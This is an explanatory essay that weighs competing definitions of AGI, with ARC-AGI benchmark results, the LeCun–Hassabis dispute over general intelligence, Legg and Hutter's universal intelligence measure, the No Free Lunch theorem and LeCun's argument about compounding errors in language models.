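- **ARC-AGI-3**, from March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. Players have to find out what their actions do and what counts as winning, then plan how to get there.

In the first two versions, the solver has all the evidence from the start, so ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes them as measuring "passive fluid intelligence". In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to gather the evidence. Doing well on the static puzzles does not ensure success at the games. On ARC Prize's results page, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026 and 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

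The strongest models do well on all three. The scores below combine ARC Prize's results with those that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported for its standard set-up.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, developer's set-up | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
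| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Scores on the ARC-AGI tests rose quickly. The winning entry in the 2025 contest scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the 2026 winner scored 91.25 percent. Both had to run on limited hardware. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, then among the best models available, scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent on the new games in ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed them.

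The last two columns of the table differ because of what the model can keep between moves. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the developer's set-up, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the software compresses long histories to make room. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that these two changes alone tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up, but Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

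ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the standard version as a like-for-like comparison between companies, and adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The first reason is good, but the second is less convincing because people keep their train of thought between moves, so a machine that loses its own has a handicap that no human player has. Hendrycks and colleagues might still call the developer's set-up a contortion, but here the set-up has to last only for the length of a game, not for weeks.

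ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Applying this definition requires deciding which resource the learner should use efficiently.

If efficiency is measured in actions, Astra has already passed people. It used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median number of moves among players who completed a level, drawn from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize first compared models with the second-best human on each level, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded lucky runs. The median represents ordinary play more fairly and is also easier to beat.

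Measured by cost, people were still ahead in September. They cost about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

Training data is the most important resource in Chollet's ratio, but the scores don't account for it. GPT-6.2 and a child might solve the same puzzle from the same three examples, but GPT-6.2 has already been trained on an enormous amount of data. Mithil Vakde instead trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. It solved 44 percent of ARC-AGI-1 and 7 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers the test still unsolved for anyone who cares about learning from little data. Faisal mentions another small model, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2. By Chollet's definition, that result could show more intelligence than GPT-6.2's 95.8 percent,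 because the small model had far less training data.

The contest entries raise a related problem about human help. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs an open model without internet access and scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, it tries short bursts of moves, then records which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. Frieder attributes the scores to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to one idea. The system learns the rules of each game by itself, but a human engineer decided that it should work like a careful experimenter, and in Chollet's terms this is a prior.

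The progress is still real. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize guessed that even a machine able to finish the games would need many more moves than a person, and Astra proved that wrong. In its notes, Astra turned each game into a compact code of objects, positions and rules, which ARC Prize calls a symbolic world model, and used it to plan its moves. LeCun has long held that machines need world models, though he wants to build a quite different kind.

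ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is open-ended. It said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard afterward. The tests can therefore only show that a model is not AGI, which by ARC Prize's definition is true of any model that fails a game ordinary people can learn. A model that passes is given a harder test. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether machines can invent new ideas.

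### Grades in place of a single line

Morris and colleagues, who rated the models of 2023 as "Emerging AGI", use a series of grades instead of a single threshold. To earn a grade as a general system, a model has to perform at that level on most of a wide range of mental tasks. These tasks include learning new skills, so the scheme covers part of what Chollet cares about.

Their rule amounts to counting the tasks on which a system clears a bar, so it treats uneven ability differently than an average does. If the bar were 7 points out of 10 for each of Hendrycks's ten abilities, GPT-5 would clear it in four and GPT-4 in one. Better mathematics could not raise GPT-5's count, because it already passes there, and its zero in memory storage counts the same as its near miss in hearing. This seems a sensible compromise if the tasks are similar in importance, but it works badly if all the others depend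 on one that the system fails.

Grades also make it easier to describe a change. Saying that a model went from Emerging to Competent is more informative than saying it is still not AGI, and it does not require agreement on what AGI is. However, Morris and colleagues did not supply the list of tasks, so a company could pick tasks that suit its model, and the grade would then be as hard to check as a claim to have reached AGI.

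### The claim that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the claim about the models of 2023. They pointed to the models' ability to discuss almost any topic, perform many tasks, use many languages, handle more than one kind of input, and follow new instructions. They compared the models with ENIAC, the American machine of 1945 now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and awkward to use. In their view, the models were already general and their quality would improve later.

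The comparison with ENIAC is weaker than it looks. Given enough time and storage, a machine of that kind could carry out any calculation that a modern computer can. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning on Hendrycks's tests, and letting it run longer did not fix this. Developers had to find new ways of training models to reason. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig showed that the models would attempt almost anything, which is surprising, but many people would also require some success before calling a model intelligent.

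Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, and three colleagues made a stronger case in *Nature* in February 2026, when models were much better. They argue that people set conditions for machines that no human being meets. A person can be generally intelligent without being perfect, good at everything, or better than the best experts. They also argue that a machine shouldn't have to think the way humans do. Chen and colleagues say that we judge other people's intelligence by what they can do across many fields, and that the leading language models qualify by the same kind of evidence.

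This is a good answer to anyone who raises the bar after each success, but it is weaker against failures at things that nearly everyone can learn. Weeks after the article appeared, ARC Prize released its new games, and leading models scored below 0.5% on them, although members of the public had solved every one. Missing an obscure fact or a hard proof is a normal human limitation, but being unable to work out a simple game by playing it is not, and that failure counted heavily against calling those models generally intelligent. This objection no longer applies to the best models of December 2026.

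Two other objections have held up better. One is that language models lack lasting memory, for which Chen's critics can cite Hendrycks's table, at least until someone shows that newer models have it. The other is that language models need so much data to learn. A defender of Chen and colleagues can reply that how someone gained an ability is irrelevant to whether they have it, and that nobody thinks less of a doctor who took ten years to train. That reply works if intelligence means what a system can do now, but not if it means efficiency in learning, because the amount of training is then part of what is being measured.

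Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that claims like these are neither true nor false until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. The paper shows that a system can lose its status as AGI after a small change in the mix of tasks, if the change adds tasks the system fails. Khoja and Hiscott report a real case of such fragility. When an engineer enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic, the models' scores fell sharply, though the change would make little difference to a person.

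Majumdar also rejects "human-level" as a sociological comparison rather than a definition. That goes too far, because an employer or a forecaster may need a comparison with people. But Majumdar is right to demand that writers state their terms, and doing so removes much of the apparent contradiction between the published verdicts.

| Source | Models judged | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
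|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Leading models of 2023 | AGI | An open-ended range of tasks, at modest skill |
| Morris and colleagues | The same generation | "Emerging AGI" | How many tasks reach the level of skilled adults |
| *A Definition of AGI* | GPT-5 | 57% of AGI | Ten human abilities, including lasting memory |
| Chen and colleagues | Leading models of early 2026 | AGI | Breadth and depth like an individual person's |
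| ARC Prize | GPT-6 Astra | No claim of AGI | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a human |

Most of these verdicts could be true together, because the same model can attempt nearly everything, match an individual person in many fields, remember nothing from last week, and need far more data than a child. Experiments could settle the remaining factual disputes, which are narrower, such as whether a 2026 model can learn a job over several months. All five verdicts share the assumption that human beings are an example of general intelligence, which LeCun denies.

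## Is human intelligence general? LeCun against Hassabis

"There is no such thing as general intelligence," LeCun said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialized and its generality is "simply an illusion".

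He gave chess as an example. "We suck," he said, because a good player has to search a branching tree of moves and replies, and the brain is too slow and has too little memory to search much of it. He also brought up Moravec's paradox, which is that tasks people find hard are often easy to automate, while tasks they find easy are often hard to automate. For example, computers have been able to solve calculus problems for decades, but robots still cannot do things that any cat can.

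Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that the brain's design is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of an all-purpose computer. He wrote that such a system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with DeepMind, posted that Hassabis was right.

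LeCun answered more fully in February 2026, in the paper on superhuman adaptable intelligence written with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, but say it would make little difference if they were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". In their view, people think their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

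LeCun has the stronger argument about Turing machines. A cheap laptop with unlimited memory could run any program too, and nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. With unlimited time, a machine could also solve many problems by trying every possible answer. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) points out that this "might not require much intelligence at all". Hassabis is more persuasive when he mentions the invention of chess, because that concerns what people have done with limited brains.

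### Scrambled eyesight

LeCun had been making this argument for years. In a 2019 interview, transcribed in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, he called it "a quasi-mathematical demonstration". The optic nerve has about a million fibers. LeCun imagined a device in front of a person's eye that rearranges all the pixels in a fixed but random order. The same information still reaches the brain, but points that are close together in the world now arrive at distant parts of the visual cortex, where the neurons have no connections with each other. He saw no way for the person to learn to see normally.

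He then counted the possible rules for recognizing something. If each fiber is either on or off, a million fibers can form 2^1,000,000 patterns. A rule assigns yes or no to every pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules, and the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of them. He agreed that people are general with respect to the things they can imagine, but said those are a tiny subset of what is possible.

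The scrambled pixels are good evidence that human vision is specialized. A plain neural network, in which every input connects to every unit of the next layer, would learn equally well from scrambled and normal images, because nothing in its design depends on which pixels are neighbors. LeCun's convolutional networks would do much worse on scrambled images because their design relies on neighboring pixels usually belonging together, which is also why they do better than plain networks on normal images.

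The counting argument applies to machines as well as to people. To store one arbitrary yes-or-no rule for 60 inputs, a machine would need a table with 2^60 entries, about a billion billion, because a typical rule has no pattern that would make the table shorter. For a million inputs, the table would not fit in the observable universe. Any physically possible machine, including any that LeCun hopes to build, can therefore handle only a tiny share of the possible rules. If "general" means able to handle a large share of them, nothing can be general, and the argument does not identify a weakness particular to people.

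### A formula for universal intelligence

Universal intelligence, which Hassabis accused LeCun of mixing up with the general kind, has an exact definition. Legg and Hutter start from an informal one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- **π** is the agent, which can be a program, a person or anything else that chooses actions.
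- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments whose behavior a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so it measures complexity.
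- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ(π)**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, two coins are tossed repeatedly and the agent guesses how many will land heads each time. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. An agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in and loses reward while finding out, so agents that learn faster score higher.

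Suppose there were only two environments, with descriptions 3 and 5 bits long. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist with full marks in the complex environment and none in the simple one would score 1/32, or about 0.03. An agent with half marks in both would score about 0.08. Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, has very low universal intelligence. They rank it below a crude program that only records which action has worked best after each observation, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment.

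The weights have to be unequal because infinitely many equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter justify their choice of weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives the first four numbers and then 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

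Nobody can calculate the score, even for a very simple agent, because it depends on shortest programs, as Chollet's ratio does. To find K(μ), someone would have to show that no shorter program describes the environment. However long the shorter candidates are run, some will not have finished, and there is no general method for telling whether those will eventually produce the right output or run forever. The lengths also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes each length by at most a fixed number of bits, but that can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter admit that they have no elegant solution to this problem.

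They present the formula as a definition rather than a test, and suggest estimating its value by generating random programs, using them as environments, and weighting the results. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such an estimate in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and warned that this is not straightforward because the measure is "only asymptotically computable". More computation can bring an estimate closer to the true value, but nobody can tell how close it is.

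Legg and Hutter, who defined universal intelligence, did not know how well people would score on it. They wrote that much of the brain processes signals from the human senses and is therefore "quite specialised", and that some learning algorithms might not be far behind people. So they had doubts like LeCun's about whether humans have much universal intelligence. Hassabis can easily accept that, because his claim was about general rather than universal intelligence.

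### The paper against AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues first consider two things people might mean by calling human intelligence general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can train for any task, whether plumbing or advanced mathematics. They reject both as circular, arguing that people define generality by what humans do and then find that humans have it.

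Goldfeder and colleagues illustrate the limits of human training with Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. A programmer can now fairly easily write software that beats him. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

That seems true, but it concerns how well people play chess, not how many things they can learn. Legg and Hutter use chess to make the opposite point. They write that if someone changed the rules, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Carlsen could also have become a passable lawyer or cook. The paper's remark that people cannot navigate by echoes, as bats do, is better evidence of narrowness, because people almost entirely lack that ability.

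Goldfeder and colleagues then sort definitions of AGI by whether they concern doing or learning, and by scope. The scope can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. OpenAI's charter, for example, is about doing important human tasks. They also set three conditions for a useful definition: the goal must be feasible, anything the definition calls general must really be general, and there must be a clear measure of progress.

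The paper lists seven definitions and says that each fails at least one condition.

| Definition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult | Not consistent | Human thinking is not general |
| Hassabis: does nearly any mental task humans can | Not consistent | Leaves out physical and non-human tasks |
| Chollet: acquires skills efficiently | Not consistent | He calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense" |
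| OpenAI's sentence on economically valuable work, credited to Morris and colleagues | Not consistent | Covers only tasks with economic value |
| Morris and colleagues: many tasks at or above human level | Not feasible | Too much direct performance for finite resources |
| Legg and Hutter: achieves goals in many environments | Not feasible | Includes every computable environment |
| OpenAI's sentence again, credited to OpenAI | Not assessable | The list of tasks to test keeps growing |

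OpenAI's definition appears twice in the paper, attributed to different sources and given different verdicts. Both verdicts can be right, because the paper says it names only one failure for each definition, but the repetition suggests the sorting was hasty.

The four judgments of inconsistency depend on the word "general". Hassabis could avoid the objection by calling his goal "human-level AI" and changing nothing else. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply. They insist that the wording matters when a whole field is naming its goal, because researchers who treat humans as the model of general intelligence may aim only to imitate them. This is reasonable advice about goals, but it doesn't make the definitions inconsistent.

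Goldfeder and colleagues are less convincing when they call two of the definitions infeasible. Morris and colleagues ask for a wide range of tasks, not all tasks, and an ordinary person already manages that at the human level with finite resources. Legg and Hutter's formula is a scale, which can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. Its weights add up to at most 1, so a finite number of environments carry nearly all of the total. Some finite machine could therefore come as close to the maximum as anyone likes, though it might have to be enormous. Goldfeder and colleagues also misread Legg and Hutter as emphasizing ability over adaptability, when an agent can score well only by learning quickly in environments it has not met before.

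### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

The paper's main argument against true generality is the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and others proved in several versions in the 1990s. Roughly stated, the version for learning is that all algorithms do equally well on unseen cases when their results are averaged over every possible problem.

A lamp with two switches, A and B, shows how this works. The switches have four settings: both off, only A on, only B on, and both on. The lamp can be lit or dark in each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible wirings. A learner tries the first three settings and has to predict what happens when both switches are on. Whatever it has seen, exactly two of the 16 wirings fit, one that lights the lamp in the last setting and one that leaves it dark. Any prediction is right for only one of them, so every learner is right for 8 of the 16 wirings.

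Six of the wirings are simple: always lit, always dark, the same as A, the opposite of A, the same as B, and the opposite of B. No two of these give the same results in the first three trials, so a learner that picks a simple wiring whenever one fits, and otherwise guesses, will be right about all six. A contrarian that always predicts the opposite of what this learner predicts will be wrong about them.

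| Learner | Right on the 6 simple wirings | Right on the other 10 | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers simple wirings | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Contrarian | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The two learners do equally well over all 16, as the theorem requires. But in a real house most lamps depend on one switch, so the first learner does far better there. It would still have to guess about a hallway lamp that people can turn on or off from either end.

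Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, object to weighting all problems equally. Someone who gave every possible sequence of sky colors the same probability would have to think, after a thousand years of blue, that the sky was as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Nearly all possible problems are random lists with nothing in them to learn, and failing at those is no more a defect than failing to predict coin tosses.

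The same thing happens with real neural networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) considers the 2^128 possible yes-or-no rules with seven inputs. Networks beat chance when the rule is simple, although no learner can beat it on average over all the rules. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, who work at LeCun's university, found in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that very different kinds of real data share this simplicity. They rearranged tables of data, on airline delays and clicks on advertisements for example, into images and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks learned even though the data had no spatial structure. GPT-3, an early language model, gave much higher probability to simple number sequences than to complex ones, and so did untrained versions of it.

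A general learner is therefore possible if most problems in the world are simple, but nothing guarantees that a particular learner suits the world. The contrarian would be the better electrician if houses contained mostly the other ten wirings. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says that he never meant the average over all problems as a claim about reality. He adds that the uneven distribution of real problems does not by itself show which algorithm to use.

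Even a learner with the right preference needs suitable examples. Lattimore and Hutter describe a rule that assigns each four-digit binary number its first digit. A learner that sees only the eight numbers beginning with 0 will probably conclude that the answer is always 0 and be wrong about the other eight.

Goldfeder and colleagues are thus right that no system can excel at every possible problem, but Hassabis had already conceded this. They also argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This assumes that each task needs its own share. A person who learns algebra can use it in physics, chemistry and accounting without learning it again, and the more real-world problems have in common, the less the argument applies.

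### Whether SAI avoids the same objections

The paper's proposed replacement, superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), is a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. SAI is measured by how fast the system learns new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues say the idea is closest to Chollet's, except that they refuse to call it general and see no need to use humans as the benchmark.

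SAI is consistent because it isn't defined as general, but its feasibility is harder to defend. The No Free Lunch theorem is about learning algorithms, so requiring a system to learn tasks instead of do them doesn't avoid it. SAI avoids it by covering only human tasks and useful ones, which are a small, structured subset of all possible tasks. But the definitions from Hassabis, Hendrycks and OpenAI have similar limits. SAI is also more demanding than most of them, since it requires a system that can beat the best humans at everything people do, while Hendrycks and colleagues require only the level of an educated adult.

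The paper does relax the requirement in one way, since an SAI need not have mastered every human task at once. A company could make copies of one learner and train each for a different job. Goldfeder and colleagues are less careful about which tasks count. They refer to anything *important* that people can do in the abstract, but to *any* task in the formal definition.

They say that they have not yet precisely defined "utility", or how to determine which tasks are important, and that the choice hardly affects their argument. But it can change which system their measure ranks first. Suppose one system needs 1 day to surpass people at chess and 100 days to surpass them at contract law, while another needs 10 days for each. The second is faster on average, at 10 days compared with about 50. If chess counts for twenty times as much as law, the first system's average drops to about 6 days, making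 it the faster one. Nobody can say which adapts faster without first deciding how much each task counts, the same difficulty Rebecca Johnson found in OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work".

A test of learning speed also needs a list of tasks, and that list is as endless as the one the paper objects to in tests of performance. An examiner could sample tasks from it, but sampling would work equally well for a test of performance. A developer can also easily inflate a system's learning speed by training it on ten thousand skills in advance, so that it picks up many "new" ones almost at once. Chollet's ratio counts this preparation against the system, but SAI's measure, as the paper states it, does not.

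Speed of learning is still worth measuring, because it would be a better guide than another exam score to how soon a machine could take over an unfamiliar job. Adding it to the existing definitions would be useful, but it would not solve the problems that Goldfeder and colleagues find in them.

### Specialists, generalists and the Riemann hypothesis

Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialized AI with the slogan that one AI should fold proteins and a different one should fold laundry. They support this with examples from several fields. In biology, a generalist organism has traits for many environments but never the ideal set for any one. In machine learning, training a network on several tasks can make it worse at each if the tasks compete for its capacity. Their favorite example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed specifically to predict the shapes of proteins.

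The history of the field also has plenty of evidence for the other side. Goldblum and colleagues observe that researchers once built a different kind of system for each task, with hand-made features for images and other methods for text, and that a single design, the transformer, now handles them all. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that developers need less expert knowledge as computing power grows, but maintain that a system will still do better at proteins if it concentrates on them.

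Mathematics became a hard case for this view nine months after the paper appeared. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted it. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger result than the one OpenAI had released in September on the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

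*AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) notes that Claude is a large language model. People use it for letters and computer code as well as for number theory. Its breadth evidently did not keep it from working at the forefront of a highly specialized field, and may even have helped, since a long proof can draw on many branches of mathematics.

A defender of the paper could reply that Alpöge is a specialist and Lean is a specialized tool, and that a company can give a general model a great deal of extra training in mathematics. The most important reply is that Goldfeder and colleagues make a claim about equal resources, and the proof does not show what a system built only for mathematics would have done with the same money and computing power.

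But resources are seldom equal in practice. Millions of customers with different needs can share the cost of a general model, so its developer can afford to spend far more on it than anyone would spend on a machine for number theory. The general model may then outperform a specialized one, even if the specialized one would make better use of each dollar. The paper also allows that a general model could match a specialized one if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending different inputs to different parts of the network. With that exception, almost any success by a general model could count as a success for specialization, which makes the claim difficult to test.

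The paper's advice may still be sound for proteins. AlphaFold's task has a fixed form and a single clear goal, and skill at conversation would probably add little. Research mathematics is less predictable, because nobody knows beforehand which ideas a proof will need.

### How much of the dispute is about words

LeCun and Hassabis disagree very little about what people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues write that humans can accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", and Hassabis grants that every finite mind is somewhat specialized. Both could accept that people can learn many things but far from everything. LeCun judges human intelligence against all possible problems and finds it narrow, while Hassabis compares it with everything else known in the universe and finds it broad. For most purposes Hassabis's comparison is more useful, because employers and governments want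 to know how machines will handle the problems that arise in practice.

For a time, LeCun and Hassabis also agreed about the limits of large language models. At Davos in January 2026, a month after their quarrel, both said that these models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called the systems of that time "nowhere near" it (Fortune, 2026). Their argument over the word "general" was therefore not about how good existing models were.

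LeCun has since said that language models are not intelligent at all, because real intelligence appears when someone solves new problems without prior training. According to The Decoder, he borrowed a thought from the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence lies in how someone copes once their knowledge runs out. LeCun rejects the term "general intelligence", but his standard, the ability to solve new problems, is very close to what other people mean by it.

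Part of the dispute is about words, and the rest is about where to spend money and effort. A laboratory has to decide whether to train one broad model or to build and coordinate many specialists, and the results in mathematics count in favor of the broad model. It also has to decide whether that model should predict text or, as LeCun prefers, abstract representations of the world. Goldfeder and colleagues claim that the errors of language models grow exponentially with the length of what they write. If that were true, a proof of 17 million lines should have been far out of reach.

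## LeCun's case that language models cannot reach human level

LeCun argues that language models make too many errors in long outputs, learn from too little information about the world, and lack several abilities that a human-level system would need. Each argument could fail without affecting the others. For example, a model might write a very long proof without a mistake and still be useless for running a household robot.

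### Errors that multiply

A language model generates text autoregressively, which means one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the tokens before it. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and adds it to the text. A bad choice therefore becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

LeCun turned this into a formula in a 2023 thread on social media, which someone copied to the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"). Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

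(1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of error per token, is 0.01, the probability of a correct answer is 37 percent for 100 tokens and about 0.004 percent for 1,000. LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller, but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely." Halving e only doubles the length of the answer a model can produce with the same chance of being correct. He concluded that a solution would require language models that are not autoregressive.

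Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes e is the same at every step, errors are independent, and nothing repairs an error once made.

LeCun has called the independence of errors a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each and gets 1 percent of all the tokens wrong. If the errors fall at random, almost every answer contains some. But if the model made all its errors in answers to ten questions it misunderstood, the other 90 answers contain none.

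Correcting errors makes an even bigger difference. The last column below assumes that the system catches and fixes 95 percent of its errors, so 0.05 percent of steps leave a lasting error.

| Steps | Correct with e = 1%, no repair | Correct with e = 1%, 95% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 61% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.7% |

The chance of success still falls toward zero because one error in twenty is permanent. Miranda's alternative model also drops the assumption that some errors are permanent, so a system can return to the right path at any later step. If the system has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step and a 20 percent chance of recovering at each step after an error, it will be on the right path about 95 percent of the time (0.20 / 0.21), whether it has taken a thousand steps or a million.

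Which model fits depends on whether the system can find and undo its mistakes. A robot can't undo dropping a plate, but Claude can retry a step in a proof when a Lean checker rejects it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines of Lean. To have an even chance of writing that many lines without any repair, Claude could make only about one error per 25 million lines. It didn't have to be nearly that accurate, because it could correct the errors the checker found.

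A model can also correct itself without a checker. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* explains that a language model carries no hidden state from one token to the next, only the text so far. A wrong statement in that text can therefore cause later errors, but the model can also reread the statement and detect the mistake.

LeCun has not given up the argument, which Goldfeder and colleagues repeated in February 2026. They cited a slide from LeCun's 2024 Harvard lecture that shows the same formula but does not measure what models do.

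Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a more careful version of this argument. Every task has a ceiling on reliability because the request leaves some things unspecified. For example, a model asked to write the email that someone's manager would like best can't always get it right without knowing the manager. More context would reduce some of this uncertainty, but some of it is a matter of taste. Majumdar argues that autoregressive generation lowers the ceiling further, by an amount that depends on how closely the parts of the output are connected. This further reduction partly supports LeCun, but the ceiling itself also applies to people and to any other kind of AI.

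### How long a task AI agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has people and AI agents attempt a set of mostly software tasks. An agent's "time horizon" is how long a person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) reported that the horizon was about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January she had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

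LeCun's formula is compatible with this trend. If nothing else changes, doubling the horizon means halving the rate of lasting errors, and he always granted that training could reduce errors. But nothing in the formula implies that the reductions will stop at any particular point, and people also make mistakes in a week's work, so the formula can't show that language models will stay below human level.

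Success also falls more slowly with task length than the formula predicts. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6 were an 80 percent chance of completing tasks of about an hour and a 50 percent chance of completing tasks of 14.5 hours. If the model failed at a constant rate per hour of work, an 80 percent chance at one hour would imply less than 5 percent at 14.5 hours. This is evidence against a constant error rate, but not necessarily for self-repair, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which would also make success fall more slowly.

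The exact horizons are uncertain. Cotra's 12 hours had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour "work week" could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that equal multiples are not equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

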